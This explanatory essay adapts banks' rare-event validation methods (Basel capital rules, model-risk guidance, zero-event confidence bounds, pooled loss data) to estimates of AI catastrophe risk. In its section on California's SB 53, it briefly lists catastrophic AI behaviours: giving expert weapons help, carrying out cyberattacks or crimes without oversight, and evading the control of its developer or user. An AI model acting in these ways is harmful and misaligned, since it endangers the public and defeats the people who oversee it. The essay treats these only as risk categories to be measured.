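# Using banks' methods for validating rare-event estimates on the risk of AI catastrophe

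## How banks check estimates of events that have hardly ever happened

A rare-event estimate is an estimated probability, or size of loss, for an event with few or no observed cases. Banks routinely produce such estimates because their regulators require them to hold enough capital to survive losses that most banks have never suffered. The record of past losses is too short to confirm the estimates, so banks and their supervisors check them by sharing records of losses, asking experts for scenarios, reasoning backwards from an imagined failure, and adding margins for error. They call this checking validation, meaning an independent examination of whether a risk model (the calculation that produces a risk estimate) is sound and fit for its use.

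People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to make estimates with the same difficulty. Some estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, an event that does very great harm and to which an AI system materially contributes. Others calculate how much harm criminals or terrorists might do in a year with the help of an AI model. There is hardly any record to check either kind of estimate against. Banks are a natural place to look for help because they have had to defend such estimates to supervisors who could reject them.

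### The one-in-1,000-year loss

A bank that lends money loses some of it every year. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from many countries agree on common rules, calls the average amount the expected loss in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). The bank treats this loss as a cost of doing business and covers it with the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. In some years losses run far above the average. Interest can cover only part of the excess, because borrowers will not pay rates high enough to cover all of it. The rest comes out of capital, the funds that take losses before the bank's lenders do.

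The Committee based capital requirements on how often supervisors are willing to see a bank fail, because requiring capital equal to everything a bank has lent would be very expensive protection against a very unlikely event. It chose a confidence level of 99.9% over one year, which means that a bank's losses should exceed its capital on average once in a thousand years, or that about one bank in a thousand should fail in a typical year. It chose such a high level partly because some of what counts as capital absorbs losses poorly, and partly to protect against errors in the banks' own estimates.

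An invented example shows how a bank gets from ordinary data to a figure for the thousand-year loss. Suppose that it has lent $10 billion for one year to large companies, that 1% of such borrowers default in an average year, and that the bank loses 45% of what a defaulting borrower owes. Its expected loss is 1% × 45% × $10 billion, or $45 million. The Basel formula then converts the average default rate, PD, into the default rate of a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse:

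bad-year default rate = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

N is the cumulative normal distribution (the bell curve) and G is its inverse. R is a correlation that measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together with a single common factor, roughly the state of the economy. The Committee's formula gives an R of about 0.19 for companies like these. The bad-year default rate is then about 14%, and the bad-year loss is about $631 million. Subtracting the expected loss gives a capital requirement of about $586 million.

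No lending records cover a thousand years, so the 14% is calculated from the 1%, the bell curve and the correlation. The Committee estimated the correlation from company default records held by G10 supervisors. If the bell curve describes ordinary years well but terrible years badly, the $586 million is wrong, and data from ordinary years won't reveal the error.

The difficulty is greater for operational risk, the risk of loss from causes such as fraud, hacking, failed systems and human error. Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), which regulators have since withdrawn, a bank could calculate its capital for these losses with its own risk model if the model met a comparable standard of 99.9% confidence over one year. The bank needed at least five years of its own loss data. The Committee acknowledged that estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable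 for business lines with few past losses and a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a handful of enormous losses make up much of the total. In those cases, banks might have to rely more on scenarios and on judgements about their controls.

### Why back-testing cannot settle the matter

Back-testing means comparing a risk model's forecasts with what then happened, and it works well for some bank estimates. A trading desk may estimate the loss it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. A year has about 250 trading days, so two or three breaches are unremarkable, but fifteen would show that something is wrong. Supervisors chose a one-day horizon for these tests because trading portfolios change a lot over several days. According to the rulebook of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, these changes mean that a comparison over a longer horizon would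 probably tell supervisors little.

The thousand-year loss has a one-year horizon, so a bank gains only one observation a year, and its business changes in the meantime. Suppose a bank claims a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruinous loss in a year when the true chance is 1 in 100. It still has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without such a loss, compared with 99% if its claim were correct. Ten years without a ruinous loss therefore provide very little evidence about whether the estimate is correct or ten times too low. The bank's own failure would provide much stronger evidence, but too late for the bank to use it.

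The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises banks and insures their deposits, advises in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* that banks should still back-test risk models with long horizons, comparing their forecasts with actual outcomes. In the meantime, banks should watch early-warning measures and the models' performance over shorter periods. The guidance describes these checks as complements to back-testing, not replacements for it. Whether a model's short-run performance carries over to rare, extreme losses depends on the same assumptions that were in doubt to begin with.

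### Validation in the 2011 guidance

The FDIC's text, adopted in 2017, is a version of a document written in 2011 by the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The document is generally known as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. It defines a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition includes methods whose inputs come wholly from expert judgement, as long as the output is a number. This matters for AI, where expert judgement is often most of the available evidence.

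They divided validation into three parts, one of which is the evaluation of conceptual soundness. This means examining how the risk model is built and whether the evidence supports building it that way. Reviewers can do this before any loss occurs. They read the documentation, compare the method with alternatives, check whether the data resemble the bank's actual business, and change the inputs to see how far the output moves. Where the risk model rests on judgement, they check whether its builders applied that judgement systematically and wrote down their reasons.

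Work on the 99.9% standard itself shows how much such scrutiny can find. *99.9%*, a Bank of Finland paper by Kiema and Jokivuolle (2013), notes that only a quarter to a half of the capital required by Basel II had to be of a kind that absorbs losses. It estimates that, for a bank with loans of average quality, this part would cover unexpected losses with a probability of only 95% to 99%. At 95%, the bank would fail about once in twenty years. The 2008 financial crisis gave Kiema and Jokivuolle a reason to look into this, but their argument depends on what the rules counted as capital, so a careful reader could have made it before any bank failed. Their estimate also comes from a risk model and needs the same scrutiny.

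Ongoing monitoring, another part of validation, continues for as long as the bank uses the risk model. Staff check that the inputs are still accurate, that the computer code is still correct, and that the bank is using the risk model only for its intended purposes. They also benchmark it by comparing its results with those of a different method or data set. Agreement counts in the risk model's favour, but the agencies cautioned banks against relying on it too much. Two methods may agree only because they share an assumption.

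The remaining part, outcomes analysis, compares a model's outputs with what happened, and includes back-testing. It largely fails for a thousand-year loss, so validation relies mainly on the other two parts.

Who checks a risk model matters as much as what they check. The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a risk model's limitations and bring about changes. It depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. They should have no stake in the outcome, understand both the mathematics and the business, and have enough standing that somebody acts on what they find. The FDIC text suggests judging influence by whether there is a pattern of actual cases in which the bank changed a risk model, or stopped using it in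 some way, because of a validation. It also notes that people who use a risk model do question it, but are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage. The same must be true of an AI developer looking at a low estimate of the danger of its own product.

The agencies also said what a bank should do if it cannot validate a risk model before using it because of "data paucity or other limitations". The bank should document the fact and tell senior management and everyone else who relies on the results. It should also reduce the uncertainty with compensating controls, which are restrictions or safeguards that a bank imposes because it cannot validate the risk model. The Federal Reserve's examples were adjusting the output, restricting what the bank may use the risk model for, and relying on other methods alongside it. The agencies warned that an adjustment that looks cautious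 may not be. If validators find faults too severe to repair, the bank should reject the risk model.

This clause is the most useful part of the document for anyone dealing with rare events. It lets a bank use an estimate that the available data cannot confirm, provided the bank admits what it could not check and acts more cautiously than the estimate alone would require. The agencies left the bank to decide how much more cautious to be.

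### The 2026 revision

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps a shorter version of effective challenge and the three parts of validation, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They said that it contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

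The sentence about data paucity is gone. The nearest equivalent is advice for a bank that has to use a risk model before validation is complete, for example because of an urgent business need. The bank should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, inform the people affected, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This advice is sensible when validation is delayed, but it fits less well when the data will never arrive.

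The agencies also excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the new guidance. They did so because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change. In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of these systems. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026).

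The exclusion matters less for estimates of AI catastrophe than it may seem to. The agencies were writing about AI systems that a bank uses as tools, and about whether the bank can trust their output, whereas an estimate of the chance of catastrophe is a calculation that people make about an AI system. A different difficulty is that the 2026 text narrows the word "model" to complex quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic of the sort found in spreadsheets, which is all that some AI risk estimates involve. The 2011 definition would cover those estimates, so the superseded guidance is the better standard for this purpose.

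### The estimates that need checking

Estimates of AI catastrophe come in several forms, and a validator would have a different amount to work with in each.

Some estimates of AI risk are forecasts of human extinction or of deaths on an enormous scale. A forecaster or panel states the probability that AI will cause such an event, often by a date decades away. The number may rest on a long argument, a rough calculation or little more than a hunch. If the forecaster has written down the reasoning, a reviewer can examine it. If not, the reviewer has no method to check for conceptual soundness.

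Others are calculations of the yearly harm from misuse. An analyst takes a scenario, such as criminals using an AI model to break into computer systems, and splits it into the steps an attacker must complete. The analyst then estimates how many attackers will try, how likely they are to get through each step and how much damage a success would do, and multiplies these to get the expected deaths or dollar losses per year. Banks handle operational risk in a similar way, and every input can be inspected. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argued that proper risk modelling needs both the causal scenario and the estimate of likelihood and severity. They found that published work usually treated the two separately, and that published attempts at estimation were largely limited to measuring what AI models can do. They pointed out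 that a capability test score is an input to a risk estimate, but leaves out who the attackers are, what they would target and how they would get from the AI model's help to actual harm.

The remaining form is a developer's yes-or-no judgement, with no probability attached, of whether its AI model has crossed a threshold. The threshold is usually a level of capability at which the developer thinks serious harm becomes a real possibility. Even the broad 2011 definition would not cover such a judgement, because the output is not a number, though the agencies added in a footnote that banks should also subject qualitative methods to a rigorous control process.

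California has given these threshold judgements some legal force. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Judging whether an estimate was reasonable is close to what a bank's validators do.

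SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. This definition comes from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

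The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the AI model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

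The legislature excluded risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm that an AI model caused together with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

This threshold is far below extinction. An event that injures 51 people can qualify, and so can a billion-dollar cyberattack that hurts nobody. The definition specifies the size of the harm and how the AI model must be involved, but not how likely an event must be for the risk to be "material".

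### Four strains on the analogy, and one claim

Four features of AI catastrophe make banks' methods harder to apply. It may be unprecedented, so no developer would have a past case to learn from. The worst versions would leave nobody to correct the estimate afterwards, whereas a failed bank leaves behind other banks and a supervisor with its files. An adversary may cause it, and can study the safeguards and change plans in response. Its probability is also non-stationary, meaning that it changes over time. Developers release new AI models every few months, so last year's record may describe a different risk.

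How much each of these matters is easier to judge on a definite case. Suppose that a developer, an invented one, publishes this claim: the chance that its AI model will materially contribute to an event above the SB 53 threshold in the coming year is 1 in 1,000. The developer explains that it expects 2 serious attempts a year to cause such an event with the AI model's help. Each attempt has to get through four steps, from obtaining that help to doing harm on the scale that the statute describes, and the developer puts the chances of success at 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The risk model is a single line:

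2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Each attempt has a 1-in-2,000 chance of succeeding, and there are two attempts a year, so the expected number of successes is 0.001 a year. The chance of at least one success is slightly lower, but with numbers this small the two agree to three decimal places. When multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each must be the chance of completing that step given that the attempt has already completed the earlier ones. An attacker skilled enough to manage one difficult step is probably better than average at the next, so an analyst who estimates each step for a typical attacker and then multiplies will get a figure that is too low.

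The claim uses the same 1 in 1,000 figure as the Basel standard, but in a different way. Bank supervisors fix the probability and the bank estimates the size of the loss, whereas the statute fixes the size of the harm and the developer estimates its probability. A bank that has underestimated its thousand-year loss can raise more capital. The developer has no equivalent fund to absorb fifty deaths, so if its estimate is wrong, it has to change whether it releases the AI model, to whom, or with what safeguards.

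A validator using the 2011 guidance could start checking the claim immediately by asking where each 0.1 came from and who, other than the developer, had tried to prove it wrong. The factors are multiplied together, so if one 0.1 should have been 0.3, the risk is three times the estimate. Outcomes analysis would help the validator much less, because if the claim is right, about one such event would occur in a thousand developer-years. A developer-year is one AI developer operating its models for one year, so this developer adds only one to the record each year.

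## What years without a catastrophe can prove

A clean record is still some evidence against a high risk, because a high risk would probably have produced an event by now. Suppose ten developers, including the one that claims a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, have each operated AI models for three years, and none has contributed to an event above the SB 53 threshold. Together they have a clean record of 30 developer-years.

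### The bound after zero events

Let p be the chance of such an event in one developer-year. If p is the same for every developer in every year, and developer-years are independent, the chance of N developer-years without an event is (1 − p)^N. The chance of 30 such developer-years is about 4% if p is 10%, 74% if p is 1%, and 97% if p is 0.1%. The record is good evidence against 10%, but it gives almost no help in choosing between 1% and 0.1%.

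To turn this into a bound, a statistician looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The result is the 95% upper confidence bound on p. Any higher value would have made the actual record less than 5% likely. For 30 developer-years, the bound is 9.5%. When p is small, the bound is about 3/N, which gives 10% here, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and that of 1 − p is very close to −p.

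By the same formula, the developer would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000. Ten developers would take 300 years to collect that many. At 50% confidence, where the bound is the value of p that gives a clean record an even chance, the developer would still need about 700 developer-years.

A large error in the developer's risk model could go unnoticed. If each of its three factors of 0.1 should have been 0.4, and the other nine developers were equally dangerous, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.064 a year for each developer, 64 times the published figure. The chance of 30 developer-years without a catastrophe would still be about 15%.

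The 9.5% bound is a confidence limit, not an estimate of the risk, and it does not make a risk of 9% likely. Concluding that there is a 95% probability that the true risk is below 9.5% would require a prior, a view of how likely each value of p was before anyone looked at the record. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) shows that, when the events are independent, the confidence bound exactly equals the Bayesian bound for one particular prior, which is slightly more pessimistic than treating all values of p as equally likely.

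He also pointed out that someone who adopts the equal-likelihood prior can use the average of the updated beliefs instead of choosing a confidence level. After N clean developer-years this average is 1/(N + 2), or about 3% when N is 30. But that prior starts from an average yearly chance of catastrophe of 50%, which hardly anyone believes. A person who starts close to the developer's 0.1% will barely move from it, because that person already expected about 30 clean developer-years out of 30.

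### Portfolios in which nobody has defaulted

Banks have the same problem when they lend to governments, other banks or a few very large projects. These borrowers may go years without a default, but a default rate of zero is not a prudent basis for setting capital. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) proposed using the upper confidence bound as the estimate, together with a rule they called most prudent estimation.

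In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in its safest grade, A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, and none defaults in a year. The method assumes only that the bank has ranked the grades correctly. At worst, A is as risky as B and C, so the bank can pool all 800 borrowers, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.37% on A's probability of default. B is at worst as risky as C, so the bank pools the 700 borrowers in those two grades and gets a bound of 0.43%. No grade is ranked riskier than C, so the bank can use only C's own 300 borrowers, and the bound is 0.99%.

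The method lets a group count the clean records of riskier groups, but not those of safer ones. An AI developer that could show it is the most careful of the ten could therefore count all 30 developer-years. If it may be the most dangerous, it can count only its own three years, and the bound is 63%. Likewise, if the newest AI models are the most dangerous, their predecessors' clean records put no upper bound on their risk. Ten developers that all released their current models four months ago would have about 3.3 developer-years between them, and the bound would be 59%. A developer's newest model may have better safeguards and so not be the riskiest, but the method takes the ranking as given, so the developer would have to prove this some other way.

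The figures so far also assume independence. Pluto and Tasche repeated their example with correlated borrowers, using the lowest correlation in the Basel formula for companies, 12%. The 95% bound for grade A rose from 0.37% to 1.31%, because a year without defaults may have been a good year for all borrowers. Treating ten AI developers as independent favors the developer's claim for the same reason.

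According to Tasche, people within banks regularly dispute which confidence level to use, as do banks and their supervisors. He and Pluto had argued for moderate levels. Banks usually average past default rates instead, and an average has a comparable chance of being too low, so they saw little reason to hold their own method to a much stricter standard. They also wrote that the choice should take account of the damage an underestimate would do. Neither consideration favours a moderate level for AI catastrophe, because there is no average to use instead and people may die if the risk is underestimated.

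Pluto and Tasche doubted that their bounds would be much use for validation. An expert's estimate for a low-default portfolio would normally lie well below the bound, so a bank would learn little from comparing the two. Comparing the AI developer's 0.1% with the 9.5% bound is just as uninformative. The comparison could rule out only an estimate too low to fit the record, and a record with no catastrophes is consistent with any low estimate.

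### When the hazard is growing

All of these bounds count a past year of operation the same as a current one. That is doubtful for AI, because the models developers operated three years ago were much less capable. The useful quantity here is the hazard rate, the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment.

Suppose that the hazard rate has grown steadily at rate r and now stands at h for each developer. Then s years ago it was h × e^(−rs). Adding this up over the past T years gives the number of events that one developer should have expected in that time:

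h × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

If the hazard rate had stayed constant at today's rate, h, the expected number of catastrophes over T years would have been h × T. If it has instead grown exponentially at an annual rate r, T years without a catastrophe provide only as much evidence about today's risk as (1 − e^(−rT))/r years at today's rate would. If the hazard rate doubles every year, r is 0.693, and three years count as 1.26 years. If it doubles every four months, r is 2.08, and three years count as 0.48 years, less than six months.

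| Hazard rate over the three years | Effective developer-years from 30 | 95% bound on a year at today's rate | 95% bound on the coming year if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Doubles every year | 12.6 | 21% | 29% |
| Doubles every four months | 4.8 | 46% | 88% |

The last column matters because the developer's claim covers the coming year, when the hazard would keep rising. If the hazard rate doubled every four months, it would be eight times as high at the end of that year as at the start, and a clean record would rule out almost nothing.

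Waiting does not solve the problem either, because (1 − e^(−rT))/r never exceeds 1/r, however large T becomes. A developer whose hazard rate has always doubled yearly can accumulate at most about 1.4 effective years. To support a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 at today's rate, the industry would need more than 2,000 such developers, all without a catastrophe. If their hazard rates had doubled every four months, it would need more than 6,000.

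These growth rates are illustrative, as no source measures how fast the hazard of AI catastrophe is growing. Capability test scores are not enough to estimate the rate because they leave out the attackers and their targets. The hazard may also grow unevenly. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that improvements in AI models can shift the probabilities suddenly. A single AI model that made one of the attacker's difficult steps easy could raise the hazard within weeks of its release.

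The hazard might also be falling. If safeguards and defences improved faster than attackers' abilities, and the hazard rate halved every year, past years would have been more dangerous than today, so getting through them without a catastrophe would be stronger evidence that today's hazard is low. The 30 developer-years would count as about 101 at today's rate, and the bound would drop to 2.9%. A developer that wants to rely on this has to show with other evidence that the hazard is falling, because zero events are compatible with a low hazard that is rising, falling or constant.

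Even a record of many events can mislead about a trend when a few extreme ones dominate it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives an example from its analysis of deaths in war. Raw casualty counts might suggest that war has become more violent, while counts adjusted for world population seem to show the opposite. The book rejects both readings as naive because they ignore how extreme events behave.

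### Banks' remedies for changing conditions

Banks also face risks that change, and they commonly deal with them by using long-run averages, data from downturns, or shorter windows of recent data.

Long-run averages suit lending, where defaults rise in recessions and fall in recoveries. Pluto and Tasche extended their method to five years of data, the minimum history that Basel rules required, by assuming that a common economic factor moves up and down around a fixed average. They judged that years far enough apart are nearly independent, and set the correlation between the first year and the fifth below 1%. With no defaults over the five years, the 95% bound for grade A fell from 1.31% to 0.16%. This reduction depends on a stable average, which a hazard that keeps growing does not have. If the hazard doubled every year, its average over the past three years would be less than half of today's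 rate. If it doubled every four months, the average would be about a sixth of today's rate.

Banks use downturn data to correct for records that happen to come from good times. Basel rules, for example, have them estimate how much they would lose on a defaulted loan during a downturn, not just in a typical year. This requires at least one bad period on record, or a close enough substitute, and a record without a catastrophe has no bad period. If the hazard is growing, the most dangerous period is also still to come, so any selection of past years would understate the risk.

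Using only recent data reduces the error from not knowing how fast the risk is growing. Trading desks often estimate risk from recent data, or give recent days more weight, because old market conditions may no longer apply. If the ten AI developers likewise used only the last year, they would have 10 developer-years and a bound of 26%. If the hazard had in fact been doubling every four months, the correct bound from that year would be 51%, about twice as high. Using all three years and ignoring growth would give 9.5% when the correct figure is 46%, nearly five times as high. But the shorter window also raises the bound, which makes it harder for a developer to support its claim. A trading desk can discard old data because it gets about 250 new observations a year, most of them informative, whereas ten developers get ten new developer-years, probably all without a catastrophe.

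### Events that nobody survives to record

Survivorship bias is the error of treating survivors as typical of the whole group. If a hundred banks begin a decade and five fail after enormous losses, records collected only from the banks still in business will cover 95 histories and omit the five losses that matter most. The remedy is to include the failed banks, which is possible because supervisors and creditors keep the failed banks' files. Records of AI developers should likewise include those that failed. If an eleventh developer had caused a billion-dollar attack and gone bankrupt, a survey of the remaining ten would still find 30 developer-years without such an attack.

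If an event killed everybody, no one would be left to add it to the data. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that estimates of such risks from the historical record are therefore too low. They were thinking mainly of natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. The "shadow" is the set of histories that no living observer could find in the past, because those histories would have ended the observer's ancestral line.

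Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in a given period. It happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. People who are alive afterwards know that either nothing happened or they got through it. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the catastrophe happened, given that people are still here, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the catastrophe had a 0.5 chance of happening (P) and humanity had a 0.1 chance of surviving it (Q), survivors would have a 1 in 11 chance of finding it in their past. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own history would therefore underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

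Ćirković and colleagues applied this reasoning to an argument about particle accelerators. Hut and Rees had reasoned that accelerators must be safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with more energy than any accelerator could produce, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues replied that nobody could have observed any other outcome. They preferred evidence from outside the Earth's own history. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk from a passing black hole using what they know about objects near the solar system. Ćirković and colleagues also cited work by Tegmark and Bostrom, who used the Earth's late formation compared with other planets to estimate how often such a disaster destroys planets.

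Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow is irrelevant to estimating risks. He accepts that survivors will tend to have seen fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, but says that long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and that the two effects cancel out.

In an example using the original model's numbers, one catastrophe has happened in eleven periods and humanity has survived. We can compare two hypotheses, that P is 1 in 2 and that P is 1 in 11, while keeping Q at 0.1.

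- Humanity would survive all eleven periods 0.14% of the time if P were 1 in 2, and 39% of the time if it were 1 in 11. Survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1.
- Given survival, the chance of exactly one catastrophe in the record is 39% if P is 1 in 2, and about 10% if it is 1 in 11. The count, considered alone, favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1.

The combined evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, so the observed frequency is a reasonable guide. The probability of a record with k catastrophes in n periods is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k. The last factor, the chance of surviving k catastrophes, does not contain P, so it cannot affect which value of P fits best. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues accounted for how survival distorts the count but neglected the evidence that survival provides about the rate.

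Thomas also addresses the comparison with survivorship bias. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is not evidence about the diet, because the researcher selected people who had survived. If the researcher had picked the ten at random when they were young, and all had reached 100, it would be good evidence for the diet. Humanity's situation is not exactly like either case, so Thomas asks what a Martian, whose existence did not depend on the Earth's luck, would conclude. A Martian who learned that life on Earth had lasted a very long time would take it as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth knows the same facts about eruptions and history. The only other thing that person knows is "I am the one on Earth", which Thomas argues has no bearing on the rate.

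The calculation is hard to fault within the model, but it rests on a premise that philosophers dispute. Thomas assumes that the person on Earth should match their beliefs to known chances, as they would for a coin toss, even though the outcome affects how many people ever exist to do the reasoning. He defends this assumption and expects it to be controversial. His model also has a constant rate of catastrophe, so it doesn't show that the cancellation holds when the rate has recently risen. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* describes such a rise in the risk from war. It ignores survivorship bias for the years before 1960, when the chance of a conflict affecting all of humanity was negligible, and notes that this chance has been considerably higher since, especially because of nuclear weapons.

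If the catastrophe is human extinction, the 30 clean developer-years would provide no bound on the risk for Ćirković and colleagues, because the record would look the same whether the risk had been large or small. Thomas would count those years in the ordinary way, which gives a bound of 9.5%, or 21% or 46% with the two illustrative rates of growth. The choice between these views matters a great deal for asteroids, where the record covers hundreds of millions of years and would give a very low bound. It makes little difference for three years of AI, since even Thomas's view leaves the bound far above 1 in 1,000. Humanity's long survival before AI does not help either, because it is evidence about natural hazards, and Thomas says that there is not much to go on when a catastrophe would come from a new technology. An estimate of a terminal risk therefore depends almost wholly on the causal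 argument behind it, and there is no buffer against such a loss if the argument is wrong.

The dispute does not affect catastrophes that leave survivors. An attack that kills 60 people or does a billion dollars in property damage leaves plenty of witnesses, so Q is effectively 1, and the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives a correction factor of 1. Even an event with a 10% chance of killing everyone would call for a factor of no more than about 1.11. For the invented claim, which concerns the SB 53 threshold, a correction of that size is tiny compared with the gap between the developer's 0.1% and the 9.5% that 30 developer-years without a catastrophe can support.

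## Pooled records of incidents and near misses

Years without a catastrophe accumulate too slowly to support a claim that the risk is 1 in 1,000, so a shared record for AI has to include more than catastrophes. Banks faced a similar shortage of data and began to pool their records of all losses above a low threshold. These pooled loss data let each institution learn from events it has not suffered. A pool can also include near misses, which are events that went part of the way to serious harm before someone stopped them or they stopped by chance.

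### How banks share their losses

Banks founded ORX in 2002 to exchange records of operational losses, and its members still own it. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events, with gross losses of €674 billion, or about €520,000 per event. Individual losses vary widely, however. In *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) studied more than 700,000 ORX events from 74 large banks and found many small losses and a few very large ones.

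Members submit data four times a year, and ORX checks its quality before releasing it, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*. A bank may classify losses its own way internally, but it has to translate them into ORX's terms before submitting them. Under ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011), members had to report every event with a gross loss of at least €20,000 and assign it to a business line and an event type, such as internal fraud or technology failure. For losses of €10 million or more, ORX also asked for the alleged causes, the legal jurisdiction and the bank's role in the event.

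The standards also defined what counts as one event. If one wrong entry in a price file causes a bank to misprice hundreds of trades, the bank reports one event, because all the losses had the same cause. Without this rule, the same failure would appear in the pool hundreds of times.

Banks would be reluctant to describe their worst mistakes to competitors who could identify them. ORX therefore collects the country of each loss but gives members only the region. New members submit their past losses only in rounds that include at least four banks, so that nobody can tell whose losses have been added. If a bank leaves ORX, its data stay in the database. Because the data are anonymous, a bank that reads about a huge loss elsewhere cannot ask whether the other bank's controls resembled its own.

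Banks also discover and record some losses late. Aldasoro and colleagues found that banks took 251 days on average to discover a loss and another 184 days to enter it in their accounts. Internal fraud and improper business practices took longer. The latest year in the pool is therefore likely to look better than it was. ORX reported that total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but some of that year's events have probably not been discovered yet. Despite the low total, the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

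### Carrying a loss from one bank to another

*Using SAS® OpRisk Global Data to Improve Decision-Making at a Bank* (Gericke and Raubenheimer, 2020) describes three biases in outside loss data. Reporting bias arises because some losses are more likely than others to be recorded. Scale bias arises because the losses come from banks of different sizes, and control bias arises because those banks' safeguards differ in quality.

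The obvious way to correct for scale is to assume that losses are proportional to a bank's size. ORX collects data on members' gross income so that they can express losses per €100 of income. If a bank with €20 billion of income loses €40 million through some failure, a bank with €2 billion would be expected to lose €4 million. Whether this works depends on the kind of loss. Gericke and Raubenheimer found that a bank's assets helped to predict the scale of its losses, while its region did not. Torresetti and Le Pera, in *A comparison of alternative mixing models for external data in operational risk*, concluded that scaling by size did not seem sensible for the class of risk they tested, and got better results from statistical methods that blend outside data with the bank's own. Dahen and Dionne (2010), in *Scaling models for the severity and frequency of external operational loss data*,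 adjusted how often losses happen as well as how large they are.

Reporting bias can be severe when the data come from newspapers. Gericke and Raubenheimer used a commercial database of publicly reported losses to estimate how the chance that a loss becomes public varies with its size. Their estimates imply that a loss of about $218 million has a 50% chance of appearing, while a loss of $6 million has only about a 4% chance. Each recorded $6 million loss therefore represents about 28 real ones. Without this correction, an analyst would greatly overestimate how common large losses are relative to small ones.

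Gericke and Raubenheimer did not correct for control bias because they had little data on it. This would be a serious gap for an AI developer. In the invented claim, the 0.5 probability of the first step, in which an attacker obtains the AI model's help, depends directly on the developer's safeguards. Records from a developer with weaker or stronger safeguards would give a different probability, and no public source measures the difference.

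### Public records of AI incidents

The nearest public counterparts to ORX in AI are collections of news reports. The AI Incident Database numbers its incidents, and had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries from May to July. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27. Another 25 were political influence operations, and 11 involved AI agents, cybersecurity or related misuse. In one entry, scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing dog to ask its owners for vet's fees. In another, a delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter. Few of these incidents could have grown into an event above the SB 53 threshold.

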